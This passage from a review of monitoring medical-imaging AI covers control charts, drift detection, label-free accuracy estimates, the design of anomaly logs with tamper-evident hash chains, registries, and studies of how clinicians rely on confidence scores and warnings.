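where xᵢ is the day's figure and μ its normal average. The allowance k is often half a standard deviation, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit such as four standard deviations. If the daily figure rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by half a standard deviation a day on average and passes the limit in eight or nine days. The basic chart would take about 44 days on average. The cost is more false alarms, about one every 170 days if the chart watches for both rises and falls, compared with one every 370 days for the basic chart. (These figures assume independent, normally distributed daily values.) *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the design of such charts as keeping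 the false alarm rate under a chosen limit while minimising the delay in detecting important changes.

Zamzmi and colleagues compared the two charts in simulations of 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT simulation, up to 1% of slices came from the wrong direction in the first month, and 3% to 5% in the second. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The basic chart raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed inside its band. In a simulation with children's X-rays, the CUSUM chart detected the change within a day but had also given false alarms before it.

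Control charts are already in clinical use. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that logs AI-drawn radiotherapy outlines alongside the clinical ones. In six months it detected 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift. Radiotherapy is well suited to this because every patient has a clinical outline for comparison, whereas for most diagnostic software a comparison is not available as quickly.

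### Which changes the drift tests notice

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a network for detecting 14 findings. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on image features and model outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay, while the network's average AUROC barely changed.

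The stable AUROC is less reassuring than it seems because it covers the 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. Also, a program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels too.

The tests needed a lot of data. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent batch with male patients, and with 500 images per batch the test never found a significant difference. With 4,000 images, it found one only after they had replaced 40% of the batch. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many. Sensitivity also varied in ways they couldn't explain. Replacing 5% of the batch with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but it took 30% for patients over 65.

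Different tests detect different changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) showed this with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They resampled real images to create known changes and repeated each test 200 times. Comparing the diagnostic network's outputs worked best for detecting prevalence shift, while comparing image features worked best for detecting new scanners. On 250 mammogram examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The output test detected less than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women on chest X-rays. Feature tests missed more than half of the prevalence shifts.

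Running both tests also helps identify the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues first estimate the new prevalence from the network's scores, then resample the reference batch to match it and test again. If the difference in features disappears, prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. With 500 images, this method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time and scanner changes 89% of the time. Adjusting for prevalence can make scores worse when the cause is something else, as it would have with the heart model in Innsbruck.

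### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Drift tests detect change, but hospital staff want to know whether the software still works. Confirmed diagnoses may take months, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from confidence scores alone.

If the scores are calibrated, simple arithmetic is enough to estimate the system's accuracy. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) sets out the method. The scores of all flagged patients add up to the expected number of correct flags, and the scores of all cleared patients add up to the expected number of missed cases. These totals give estimates of sensitivity, predictive value and most other accuracy measures.

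The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the scores are calibrated. In the earlier worked example, 50 patients had a score of 90% and 30 of them had the disease. If the software flags only those patients, the method estimates a positive predictive value of 90% when the true value is 60%. Kivimäki (2025) points out in *Confidence-based monitoring* that calibration usually gets worse when the patients or images change. The method is therefore least reliable after such changes, which is when a hospital most needs it. Kivimäki proposes adapting the calibration to the new cases before estimating accuracy.

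Importance weighting instead uses old cases with known diagnoses, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Suppose the software was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 85% of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the software's estimated accuracy falls from 93% to 90%. The method assumes that patients with the same characteristics still have the same chance of disease. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies this as the common assumption of such methods. Importance weighting also fails if the new patients resemble none of the old ones, because there are no relevant cases to reweight.

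*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints. It assumes that the shift in features does not change the true diagnosis, which is reasonable for a worn-out X-ray tube but not for a new disease.

The evidence from medical images is mixed. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested estimates of the full table of correct and incorrect answers for chest X-rays. The estimates were reliable for real differences between datasets, but simulated changes in images and prevalence exposed important failures. A label-free estimate can't replace a proper check, but it can help a hospital decide when to pay for one.

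### Does unusual mean unreliable?

Anomaly detection relies on the assumption that software is less accurate on unusual inputs, and sometimes it clearly is. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, and the software was less accurate on all the test sets from outside the training sample.

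A detector can raise an alarm about a change in a network's features even when the network's outputs stay the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray networks in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. The last step of each network combines 1,024 features into a few outputs, and some changes to the features cancel out. For example, if an output were simply one feature minus another, adding 5 to both would not change it. Badea and colleagues made changes that cancel out in this way, at three strengths in each network. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm all six times, although every output stayed the same.

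They also altered the images in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on the outputs did so in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the features lay in directions that couldn't affect the five diagnoses studied. The size of the shift in average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score had worsened, but a poor guide to how much AUROC had fallen. A feature-based measure was the best guide to the fall in AUROC. The alterations were artificial, and both networks fell short of the study's own minimum standard for ranking patients. Two better networks later gave the same result for feature changes that couldn't affect the diagnoses.

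A feature test can detect a real change in the images that makes no difference to the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray detector whose images have slightly finer grain. The test, run on 500 old and 500 new images, gives a p-value of 0.001. Radiologists then read 1,000 of the new images and find that the software's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

Hospitals may be able to learn how a new scanner would affect a model's accuracy before buying it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a method that simulates such a change and measures its effect on accuracy. For chest X-rays from different scanners, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the method was better at separating large losses from small ones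 than at ranking similar ones.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose software uses heart tracings to find patients whose hearts pump out less than 35% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Among 10,000 patients, 300 have this condition, and the software flags 270 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. A new guideline then raises the cut-off to 40%. Another 200 patients now count as having the condition, but the software flags only 60 of them because its developers trained it to treat such patients as healthy. Its sensitivity falls to 66% (330 of 500).

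No detector in this section would raise an alarm. The patients, tracings and scores are the same as before, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests find no difference and the control charts stay flat. The label-free estimates don't change either, because they are calculated on the assumption that the relation between a tracing and its diagnosis is fixed. The hospital will find the problem only if someone considers how the guideline affects the software, or checks the software's answers against diagnoses made under the new definition.

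## What an anomaly log should record

To check the heart software against the new guideline, a hospital would need a record of the software's output for each patient and what each patient turned out to have. An anomaly log can provide this. It is a time-stamped record of detected anomalies, the software's output in those cases, and what people did about them.

Hospitals and manufacturers already keep records that overlap with an anomaly log. Suppose a patient moves during a head CT and the software flags a bleed on the blurred scan. The radiologist disagrees and orders a repeat scan, which shows no bleed.

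| Record | What it would hold about this scan | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debug log | Processing time, memory use, error codes | The radiologist's decision and the diagnosis |
| Security audit trail | Who opened the scan, when and from where | The software's score and the blur |
| Medical record | The radiologist's report and the repeat scan | The raw score, the threshold and the software version |
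| Incident report | Probably nothing, because nobody came to harm | Everything |
| Anomaly log | The blur, the score, the warning, the disagreement and the outcome | The full image and the full report, which it only points to |

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out that electronic health records log staff activity with time stamps, but not the use of AI models. Incident reports are a poor substitute because staff file so few of them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* gives the same reason for considering them probably insufficient for monitoring AI.

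### The fields, and one complete entry

For each case, the log has to record the software's input, its output, the confidence it reported, what was unusual, what the clinician saw and did, and what turned out to be true. The table shows an invented entry for the blurred scan, assuming a product that displays the chance of bleeding.

| Field | Entry | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event number and time | No. 48213. Scan received 02:14, result sent 02:16 | Links later additions to this case, and lets staff match a run of errors to something that changed that day |
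| Device and model version | Bleed detector 4.2 | Accuracy can differ between versions |
| Threshold in force | 30% | A score of 35% is a flag at this threshold but not at 40% |
| Input reference | Link to the scan in the archive, scanner model, protocol | Lets someone look at the same images again |
| Quality checks | 180 of 180 slices, movement check failed | Separates bad scans from bad analysis |
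| Raw score | 0.88 | Allows a new correction to be tried on old cases |
| Displayed score | 62% | Calibration matters for the number the clinician reads |
| Anomaly type and detector value | Poor input. One of five monitoring models agrees (20%), warning limit 40% | Shows which problem occurred and how far past the limit it was |
| Message shown | "Suspected bleed, 62%. Image blurred." Opened 02:21 | A warning that nobody opened can't have influenced anyone |
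| Clinician's action | Override: no bleed reported at 02:34, repeat scan ordered | Shows whether people accept the output |
| Outcome and its source | No bleed. Repeat CT at 09:50, second radiologist | Makes it possible to count right and wrong answers |

The raw and displayed scores differ because the product applies the prevalence adjustment described earlier, which turns 0.88 into 62% when bleeds make up 35% of the training data and 10.6% of the hospital's cases. If the hospital later finds that the adjustment was wrong, it can apply a different one to every stored raw score and compare the results with known outcomes. With only the displayed score, it would first need to know exactly which adjustment was running that night.

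The threshold needs its own field because it can vary between hospitals. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes that a site may adjust thresholds using its own past cases. The log should record the detector value even when it raises no alarm, so that the hospital can work out how many warnings a different threshold would have produced. If the software defers a case, the log should still keep the withheld score, because without it nobody can check later whether deferring was right.

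It is hard to record whether a clinician opened a result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that it built, most of which outline organs or process images rather than diagnose. Counting how often a program runs overstates its use, because some results go unread. Counting clicks on "accept" or "reject" understates it, because a radiologist can use a result without clicking anything.

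Noori and colleagues' proposed protocol, MedLog, groups similar information under nine headings: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. Scores shown to the clinician belong under outputs, but raw scores that stay inside the software belong under internal artifacts, which are optional. A hospital could therefore follow the protocol without recording the raw scores it would need to test a new correction.

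MedLog builds each entry from a series of messages. The software sends the first when it starts work on a case, so a run that crashes is still recorded. Later messages add the result, the clinician's response and the outcome under the same event number. For the blurred scan, the last message would arrive more than seven hours after the first.

### Why normal cases need entries too

An anomaly log should record every scan, including those with no warning, and whether the radiologist overrode the software, even though logging only anomalies might save effort. Suppose a hospital logged only anomalies and found at the end of a month that the detector had given 74 warnings and that radiologists had overridden the software in 23 of those cases. It couldn't tell whether 74 warnings was a lot without knowing the total number of scans, or whether 23 overrides was unusual without knowing how often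 radiologists overrode the software when there was no warning.

An anomaly log should record the total number of scans as well as the number flagged, so that readers can calculate the rate. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) studied Aidoc's bleed detector at 37 American radiology practices over six months. It flagged 13,569 of the practices' 332,809 head scans, or 4.1%.

An empty anomaly log is also ambiguous, since all may be well or the software may have stopped receiving scans. At Mayo Clinic, the weekly run count of a program that maps nerve fibres on MRI fell to zero after someone changed the text label on the scans and the routing system stopped recognising them. The count for a program that outlines the prostate also fell to zero, after a change in the hospital's technical architecture. Neither program was producing wrong answers, so a log that recorded only anomalous results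 would have stayed empty. Cook and colleagues noticed both problems from control charts and a weekly email listing run counts.

In one MedLog trial, in Ho Chi Minh City, the system created a record only when a tetanus model gave a probability above 50%. Those 3,406 records are useful for studying alerts, but on their own they can't show how often the model gave a low score to a patient who was about to get worse.

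For normal cases, the version, threshold, scores, detector value, clinician's action and outcome are enough for the calculations in the next part, so the hospital can keep full technical detail for anomalies. If even that is too much, it can log a random fraction of normal cases and weight them accordingly. The sample has to be random. Noori and colleagues warn that recording only cases that look risky biases the log towards problems people already recognise, and may leave out slow failures in routine cases.

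### What a month of entries can show

Rohren's practices each averaged about 1,500 head scans a month. In a hypothetical month of that size, the hospital logs everything and later establishes every outcome.

Thirty of the 1,500 scans (2.0%) fail an input check and get no score. The detector gives a warning on 74 of the other 1,470, an alarm rate of 5.0%.

The software flags 195 scans and clears 1,275. Radiologists reject 65 of the flags and report a bleed on 25 of the cleared scans, so they override 90 of 1,470 results, or 6.1%. They override 31% of results with a warning (23 of 74) and 4.8% of those without (67 of 1,396). Part of this difference may arise because the warning itself makes radiologists more doubtful. The hospital could test this by running the detector for a while without displaying its warnings.

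The hospital needs outcomes as well as the override rate to tell whether the software or the radiologist was right. Here, the outcomes show that 63 of the 65 rejected flags were false and 24 of the 25 added bleeds were real. They also show six bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

The displayed scores and outcomes also give a fresh reliability diagram:

| Displayed score | Scans | Average score | Bleeds | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
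|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 1,200 | 2% | 18 | 1.5% | 0.8–2.2% |
| 10% to under 30% | 75 | 20% | 12 | 16% | 8–24% |
| 30% to under 70% | 75 | 50% | 30 | 40% | 29–51% |
| 70% and over | 120 | 90% | 96 | 80% | 73–87% |

The observed frequency is below the average score in every row, but the gap is clearly more than chance only in the last row. The scores add up to about 185 expected bleeds and there were 156, an O:E of 0.85. By the earlier rule of thumb, a month with 156 bleeds is enough to estimate a calibration slope but not a flexible curve. For the curve, the hospital should combine at least two months, using the version and threshold fields to check that neither the software nor the threshold changed between them.

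### When outcomes are late, missing or selective

Outcomes are rarely all known at the same time. A bleed is often found within a day or two, on a repeat scan or during surgery. Confirming that there was no bleed takes longer and may mean waiting 30 days to see whether the patient comes back.

Suppose the hospital draws its diagram on the last day of the month. By then it has confirmed 90 of the 96 bleeds among the 120 scans scored 70% or higher, but has closed only 10 of the 24 cases without a bleed. The apparent frequency of bleeds is 90 out of 100, which matches the average score of 90%. Two months later, when every case is closed, the frequency for the same scans is 96 out of 120, or 80%. The remedy is to wait until every scan in the batch has had the same follow-up time, and to report how many outcomes are still missing.

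Many hospitals will use the radiologist's report as the outcome. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that sensitivity and specificity can't be determined in real time, and accepts comparison with the final report as a surrogate. In the invented month, this would overstate the software's sensitivity only slightly, at 84% (130 of 155 reported bleeds) instead of the true 81% (126 of 156). But, as in Würzburg, bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed (six here) would count as correct all-clears, however long the hospital kept its log. The error would also grow if radiologists tended to defer to the software.

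Rohren and colleagues used a language model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, to extract data from the reports. This makes it feasible to record outcomes for hundreds of thousands of scans, but an extraction error looks the same in the log as an error by the diagnostic software. If the log also records the source of each outcome, someone can recheck a sample.

The software can also affect which outcomes anyone discovers. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues kept logs of BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care. Patients had a 74% chance of a blood test for lactate in the four hours after a circulation alarm, compared with 60% in other periods chosen for comparison from the same patients. The researchers caution that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests, since doctors could have noticed the same decline themselves. Either way, the definition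 of circulatory failure includes a high lactate level, so extra testing after alarms makes correct alarms easier to confirm, and failures without an alarm are more likely to go unrecorded.

The problem is worst when software clears scans that no radiologist reads. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of them. If they read 120 of the 1,200 head scans with scores below 10% and found two bleeds, the estimated rate would be 1.7%, close to the true 1.5%, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 5.9%. Random sampling removes the bias, but it may take many months to produce a precise estimate.

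Some outcomes will never be certain, so Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strong each link is between an output and an outcome. A repeat CT seven hours later would be strong evidence about the blurred scan, but if the patient never returned, that would be weaker evidence, because they might have gone to another hospital.

### Keeping entries intact, and for how long

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly change it after an accident. One safeguard is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

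Fₙ = hash(entryₙ, Fₙ₋₁).

A hash turns any text into a short code and gives a different code if even one character changes. If someone alters the raw score in entry 48213 from 0.88 to 0.28, the entry no longer matches its stored code. Each code also depends on the one before it, so correcting that code would break the match for entry 48214 and every later entry. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) recommends a chain like this, with each entry signed by a key that the AI system doesn't hold. Its author is developing a tool of this kind, so he has an interest in the advice, but the method doesn't depend on his product.

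Anyone who controls both the log and the key can change entries and rebuild the whole chain, and deleting the most recent entries breaks no link. Sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day makes both kinds of tampering detectable, except in entries added since the last fingerprint was sent. The chain cannot show that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system never wrote one. The hospital can check for missing entries by comparing the number of entries with the number of scans in its archive.

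Corrections should be added as new entries, with the old ones left in place. If a pathologist changes a diagnosis, the log should keep both versions, because a reliability diagram drawn before the change used the first.

How long to keep log entries depends mainly on how long it takes to learn the outcomes. The EU AI Act's minimum of six months is ample for head bleeds. But cancers missed in breast screening may take two or three years to appear, so deleting entries after six months would remove the scores before anyone could tell which were wrong. A link to a scan is also useless once the archive has deleted the scan, so the log and the archive need the same retention period.

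The number of records differs greatly between uses. BEACON calculates a new risk every five minutes and produced 223,840 records for 212 admissions in Bern, or more than 1,000 per admission, whereas a scan program might produce one per scan. Noori and colleagues suggest logging in full detail during trials and after updates, logging only a sample in ordinary operation, and keeping summaries longer than the detailed records. For calibration, the summary has to keep each score paired with its outcome, because a calibration diagram can't be drawn from a monthly average.

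### Privacy, and who holds the log

The log contains health data and a record of how each clinician behaves. Replacing names with codes and storing links instead of images reduce the exposure, but codes give limited protection because a rare diagnosis at a known hospital on a known night may identify someone. Noori and colleagues recommend the same legal and technical protection as for health records, with access based on role. An engineer who investigates crashes, for example, doesn't need to know who the patient was.

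Clinicians may reasonably fear that a manager will use override rates to judge them. A radiologist may have a high rate simply because they work nights, when more patients move during scans. If staff expect punishment, they may stop giving honest reasons for overrides, which would make that field in the log worthless. Noori and colleagues want clinicians strongly represented on the bodies that govern these logs.

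A more basic difficulty is that ownership of the data is split when the manufacturer runs the software on its own servers. The manufacturer has the raw score, the version and the detector value, while the hospital has the clinician's action and the diagnosis. Neither can draw a reliability diagram of the raw scores without the other's data. Mayo Clinic avoids this only because it is both developer and user.

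The manufacturer and the hospital can join their halves of the record in several ways. The manufacturer can send the hospital the raw score with each result. The hospital can send outcomes back under the event number, without the patient's name. Or each can send its part to a third party, such as a registry. Noori and colleagues also describe logging at the gateway where the hospital's network exchanges data with the product. This needs no change to the product, but it captures only what passes through the gateway, which excludes any score that stays on the manufacturer's server.

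Manufacturers have reason to be cautious, since a large collection of inputs and outputs could help someone copy a model or work out which patients were in its training data. A contract that limits the log's use to monitoring can reduce some of this risk. Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't be solely responsible for monitoring, and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable it as a condition of deployment. The best time for a hospital to ask for raw scores is before it signs the purchase contract.

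### Standards, data formats and registries

The main international effort is ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard for logging by AI systems of all kinds. National standards bodies voted on the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the earlier enquiry stage. StandICT.eu's page on the international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft.

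VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German technical association that sells advice on the subject, summarises the 2025 draft standard. Routine operation, automated monitoring, and human intervention each trigger a log entry. Entries include error codes, severity, recovery actions, time stamps, and user identities where privacy permits. The draft does not require a fixed layout, but an annex offers a sample. VDE's summary mentions neither confidence scores nor later outcomes, which is understandable because the standard must also suit systems that do not make diagnoses. A medical manufacturer could probably follow the standard and still need to add the fields that calibration depends on.

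Formats for exchanging the data already exist. FHIR, a widely used standard for health records, has a record type called AuditEvent for logging activity and others for patients, observations and practitioners. Noori and colleagues suggest linking log entries to these. Mayo Clinic packages AI results as DICOM objects, the same family of formats used for scans, so existing imaging systems can transmit them. These formats make logs easier to combine, but hospitals still have to agree on what counts as an override.

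The American College of Radiology (ACR) has run Assess-AI, an AI quality registry, since late 2024. *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* describes it as the first AI registry in the world. ACR (2026) lists a dozen supported uses, including for brain bleeds, lung clots and collapsed lungs. ACR asks sites for AI results, information about the imaging study, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. In return, each site learns how often its AI agrees with its radiologists and how that rate compares with the rates at similar facilities and nationally.

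Comparing results across hospitals can help show whether a problem is local, which no hospital could see alone. If agreement on brain bleeds falls at one site but stays level elsewhere, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls everywhere after an update, the update is the more likely cause. The *Assess AI Report User Guide* also describes a report listing AI results that arrived without a matching scan or radiology report. Such results can indicate a broken connection.

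As described above, agreement counts shared mistakes as successes. The four kinds of data also don't include what the radiologist saw on the screen or whether a detector gave a warning, so the registry complements a hospital's own log but can't replace it.

### Faults that logs have exposed

The clearest published example of a dangerous fault comes from Bern. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, and sorted BEACON's predictions by the age of the latest lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, and the model had apparently learned to treat an old result as a good sign. A clinician watching the score fall could think the patient was improving when the data were just out of date.

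The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor. Their test had left out moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. The problem was visible in the log because it contained every prediction, including the low ones that triggered no alarm, and the age of each laboratory result. Logs for software that uses blood tests should therefore have a separate field for the age of each input.

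Staff had complained about BEACON's alarms in the first hour after admission, and the same log confirmed the problem. These alarms made up 16.5% of the total and came at a similar rate whether or not the patient later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending them to doctors, who are usually at the bedside at that stage.

A third example, about missed appointments rather than diagnosis, shows how a large log can reveal poor calibration in a small group. A model at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York predicted which patients would miss their visits. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, too few to noticeably affect the overall figures. Evening clinics had a different mix of services, with a much larger share of appointments in women's health.

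At Mayo Clinic, a program that outlines the arteries of the head and neck kept failing in 2024. Without a usable outline, the technicians' median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one by one, and each case looked unique. When Cook and colleagues analysed the failures together for the annual review, they traced most of them to a new type of CT scanner, and then to its very large images and very thin slices. The team stopped sending such images to the program and began work on a new model.

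These reports are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the logging systems. None compared hospitals with and without such a log, so they show that logs can expose faults, but not how often this happens in ordinary departments or whether patients benefit.

### Logs that nobody reads

Ordinary departments might not look for anomalies. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as often reactive and ad hoc. Even Mayo Clinic, which had been deploying its own programs since 2019, began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Before that, it often learned about missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

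One reply is that people don't have to read the entries. Both of Mayo's silent failures were visible in a weekly list of run counts, and software can produce the alarm rate, the override rate and the reliability diagram as easily. Somebody then has to look at a page of figures every week or month. Hard cases still take an expert's time, as the scanner problem did.

People also ignore figures that don't lead to any action. Ardic and Dinc propose tying each monitored figure to an action decided in advance, and naming who is responsible at the hospital and at the manufacturer. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping, with temporary suspension if safety is at risk. The hospital in the invented example might decide beforehand to hide the percentage and display only the flag if, for two months running, fewer than 85% of scans with scores of 70%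 or more show a bleed. It would display the percentage again once someone had recalibrated the scores. The invented month, at 80%, would count as the first of the two.

Noori and colleagues warn that targets may lead people to improve the logged figures without improving care, for instance by narrowing what counts as an adverse event. A department under pressure over its alarm rate could quickly halve it by lowering the agreement threshold below which the detector gives a warning. If the log stores the threshold and the detector value for every case, a later reader can recalculate the rate under the old threshold and see whether the change explains the drop.

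A log that nobody reads until an accident can still help investigators reconstruct which version ran and what the clinician saw. But it is no evidence that diagnoses scored at 90% are still correct about 90% of the time, unless someone has recently compared the scores with the outcomes.

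## How clinicians respond to confidence scores and warnings

A calibrated score helps patients only if clinicians use it well. The aim is what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting wrong output, while under-reliance means rejecting correct output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines automation bias as a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems even when they are incorrect.

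Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a questionnaire about trust can't establish whether clinicians rely on a system appropriately. A radiologist may say she trusts the software and still check every result, while another may distrust it but accept its all-clears because the queue is long.

Measuring reliance requires both the rate at which clinicians follow correct advice and the rate at which they resist wrong advice, because a clinician could score perfectly on one by accepting or rejecting everything. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both rates for dermatologists in an online experiment. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 decisions (10%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 decisions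 (86%).

These dermatologists resisted 86% of the advice that would have made a correct answer wrong, mainly because they resisted nearly all advice. They accepted only 10% of the advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. Overall, they gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, whereas accepting the AI's answer every time would have gained 1,384 and lost 569.

Less experienced doctors seem more willing to change a diagnosis when AI disagrees with it. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and wrongly change 1.5%. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* cites similar findings for skin cancer. Experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI if they felt sure, while inexperienced ones more often accepted advice that contradicted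 their own judgment.

### Experiments with the confidence display

Low scores seem to make clinicians more cautious. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images alone and ten with the software's suggestion. In three further rounds of ten, they also saw the probability of each answer. In the last two rounds, the software also marked the suspected tumour.

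When the software's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians rated their trust 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no score. They rated their agreement 0.19 points lower, and they took longer. Scores of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points. The abstract describes this increase as substantial, but it was not statistically significant.

The design doesn't rule out other explanations. The software probably gave lower scores on harder images, and clinicians may have doubted its answers on those images regardless of the score shown. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference. A stronger design would show two groups the same image and answer, with a low score for one group and a high score for the other.

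The study's accuracy result is hard to believe, and an error in the table seems more likely than a real effect. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high confidence scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020) and low scores lowered it by 8.7 points (p = 0.675). If those figures are right, the first estimate was about 30 times as precise as the second, even though both came from the same 28 people.

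The randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues later ran provides better evidence on accuracy. Its results appeared in a preprint of the same title, posted on 2 June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate and clinically significant errors.

Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The ratings came from averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. Stanford's monitor for brain bleeds similarly measures agreement among separate networks. Physicians who saw the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% interval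 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings had unusually many chances to help.

Clinicians can also accept a model's wrong answer when they are shown its uncertainty score. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which five medical experts looked at images of blood cells alongside a model's answer and uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong answers (40%). The researchers had deliberately chosen half of the wrong answers to have low uncertainty, so the score was misleading in those cases. The study had no comparison group, so the 40% doesn't show whether the scores helped in the other cases.

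None of these experiments compared calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones. A direct test would keep the AI's answers the same and change only the percentages, showing one group 70% and the other 90% beside answers that are right 70% of the time. Until someone does this, the case for calibration rests mainly on the arithmetic of treatment thresholds, which assumes that doctors treat the score as the actual probability that the answer is right.

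A study of radiologists using language models for chest imaging offers indirect support. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, successful collaboration was more likely when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when the reader had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). But models tend to be confident about cases they get right, so readers could have done better on those cases without paying attention to the model's confidence.

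### Reading a percentage correctly

A doctor who sees "75%" has to know what it is a probability of and what to do about it. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons liked a certainty score for its simplicity, but many didn't know what value was safe to act on. One asked whether 75% was "good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid", the main artery to the brain. Another expected to accept a score of 80% if the other scores on the screen were in the 60s and reject it if they were in the 90s, even though a calibrated 80% means the same chance of being correct in both cases.

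Clinicians may also draw a conclusion from the wrong number. A doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* had heard in a briefing that the software's sensitivity was high, and took this to mean that an X-ray reported as normal probably was normal. That inference is safe where disease is rare, but where disease is common the doctor would need to know what share of the software's normal results are correct, which also depends on prevalence.

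Combining the software's opinion with one's own is even harder. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and the software each put one patient's chance at 50% after analyzing an X-ray. If the two opinions rested on independent evidence, each would multiply the odds by 9, and the combined chance would be 90%. If both came from the same faint shadow, the software would add no information and the chance would still be 50%.

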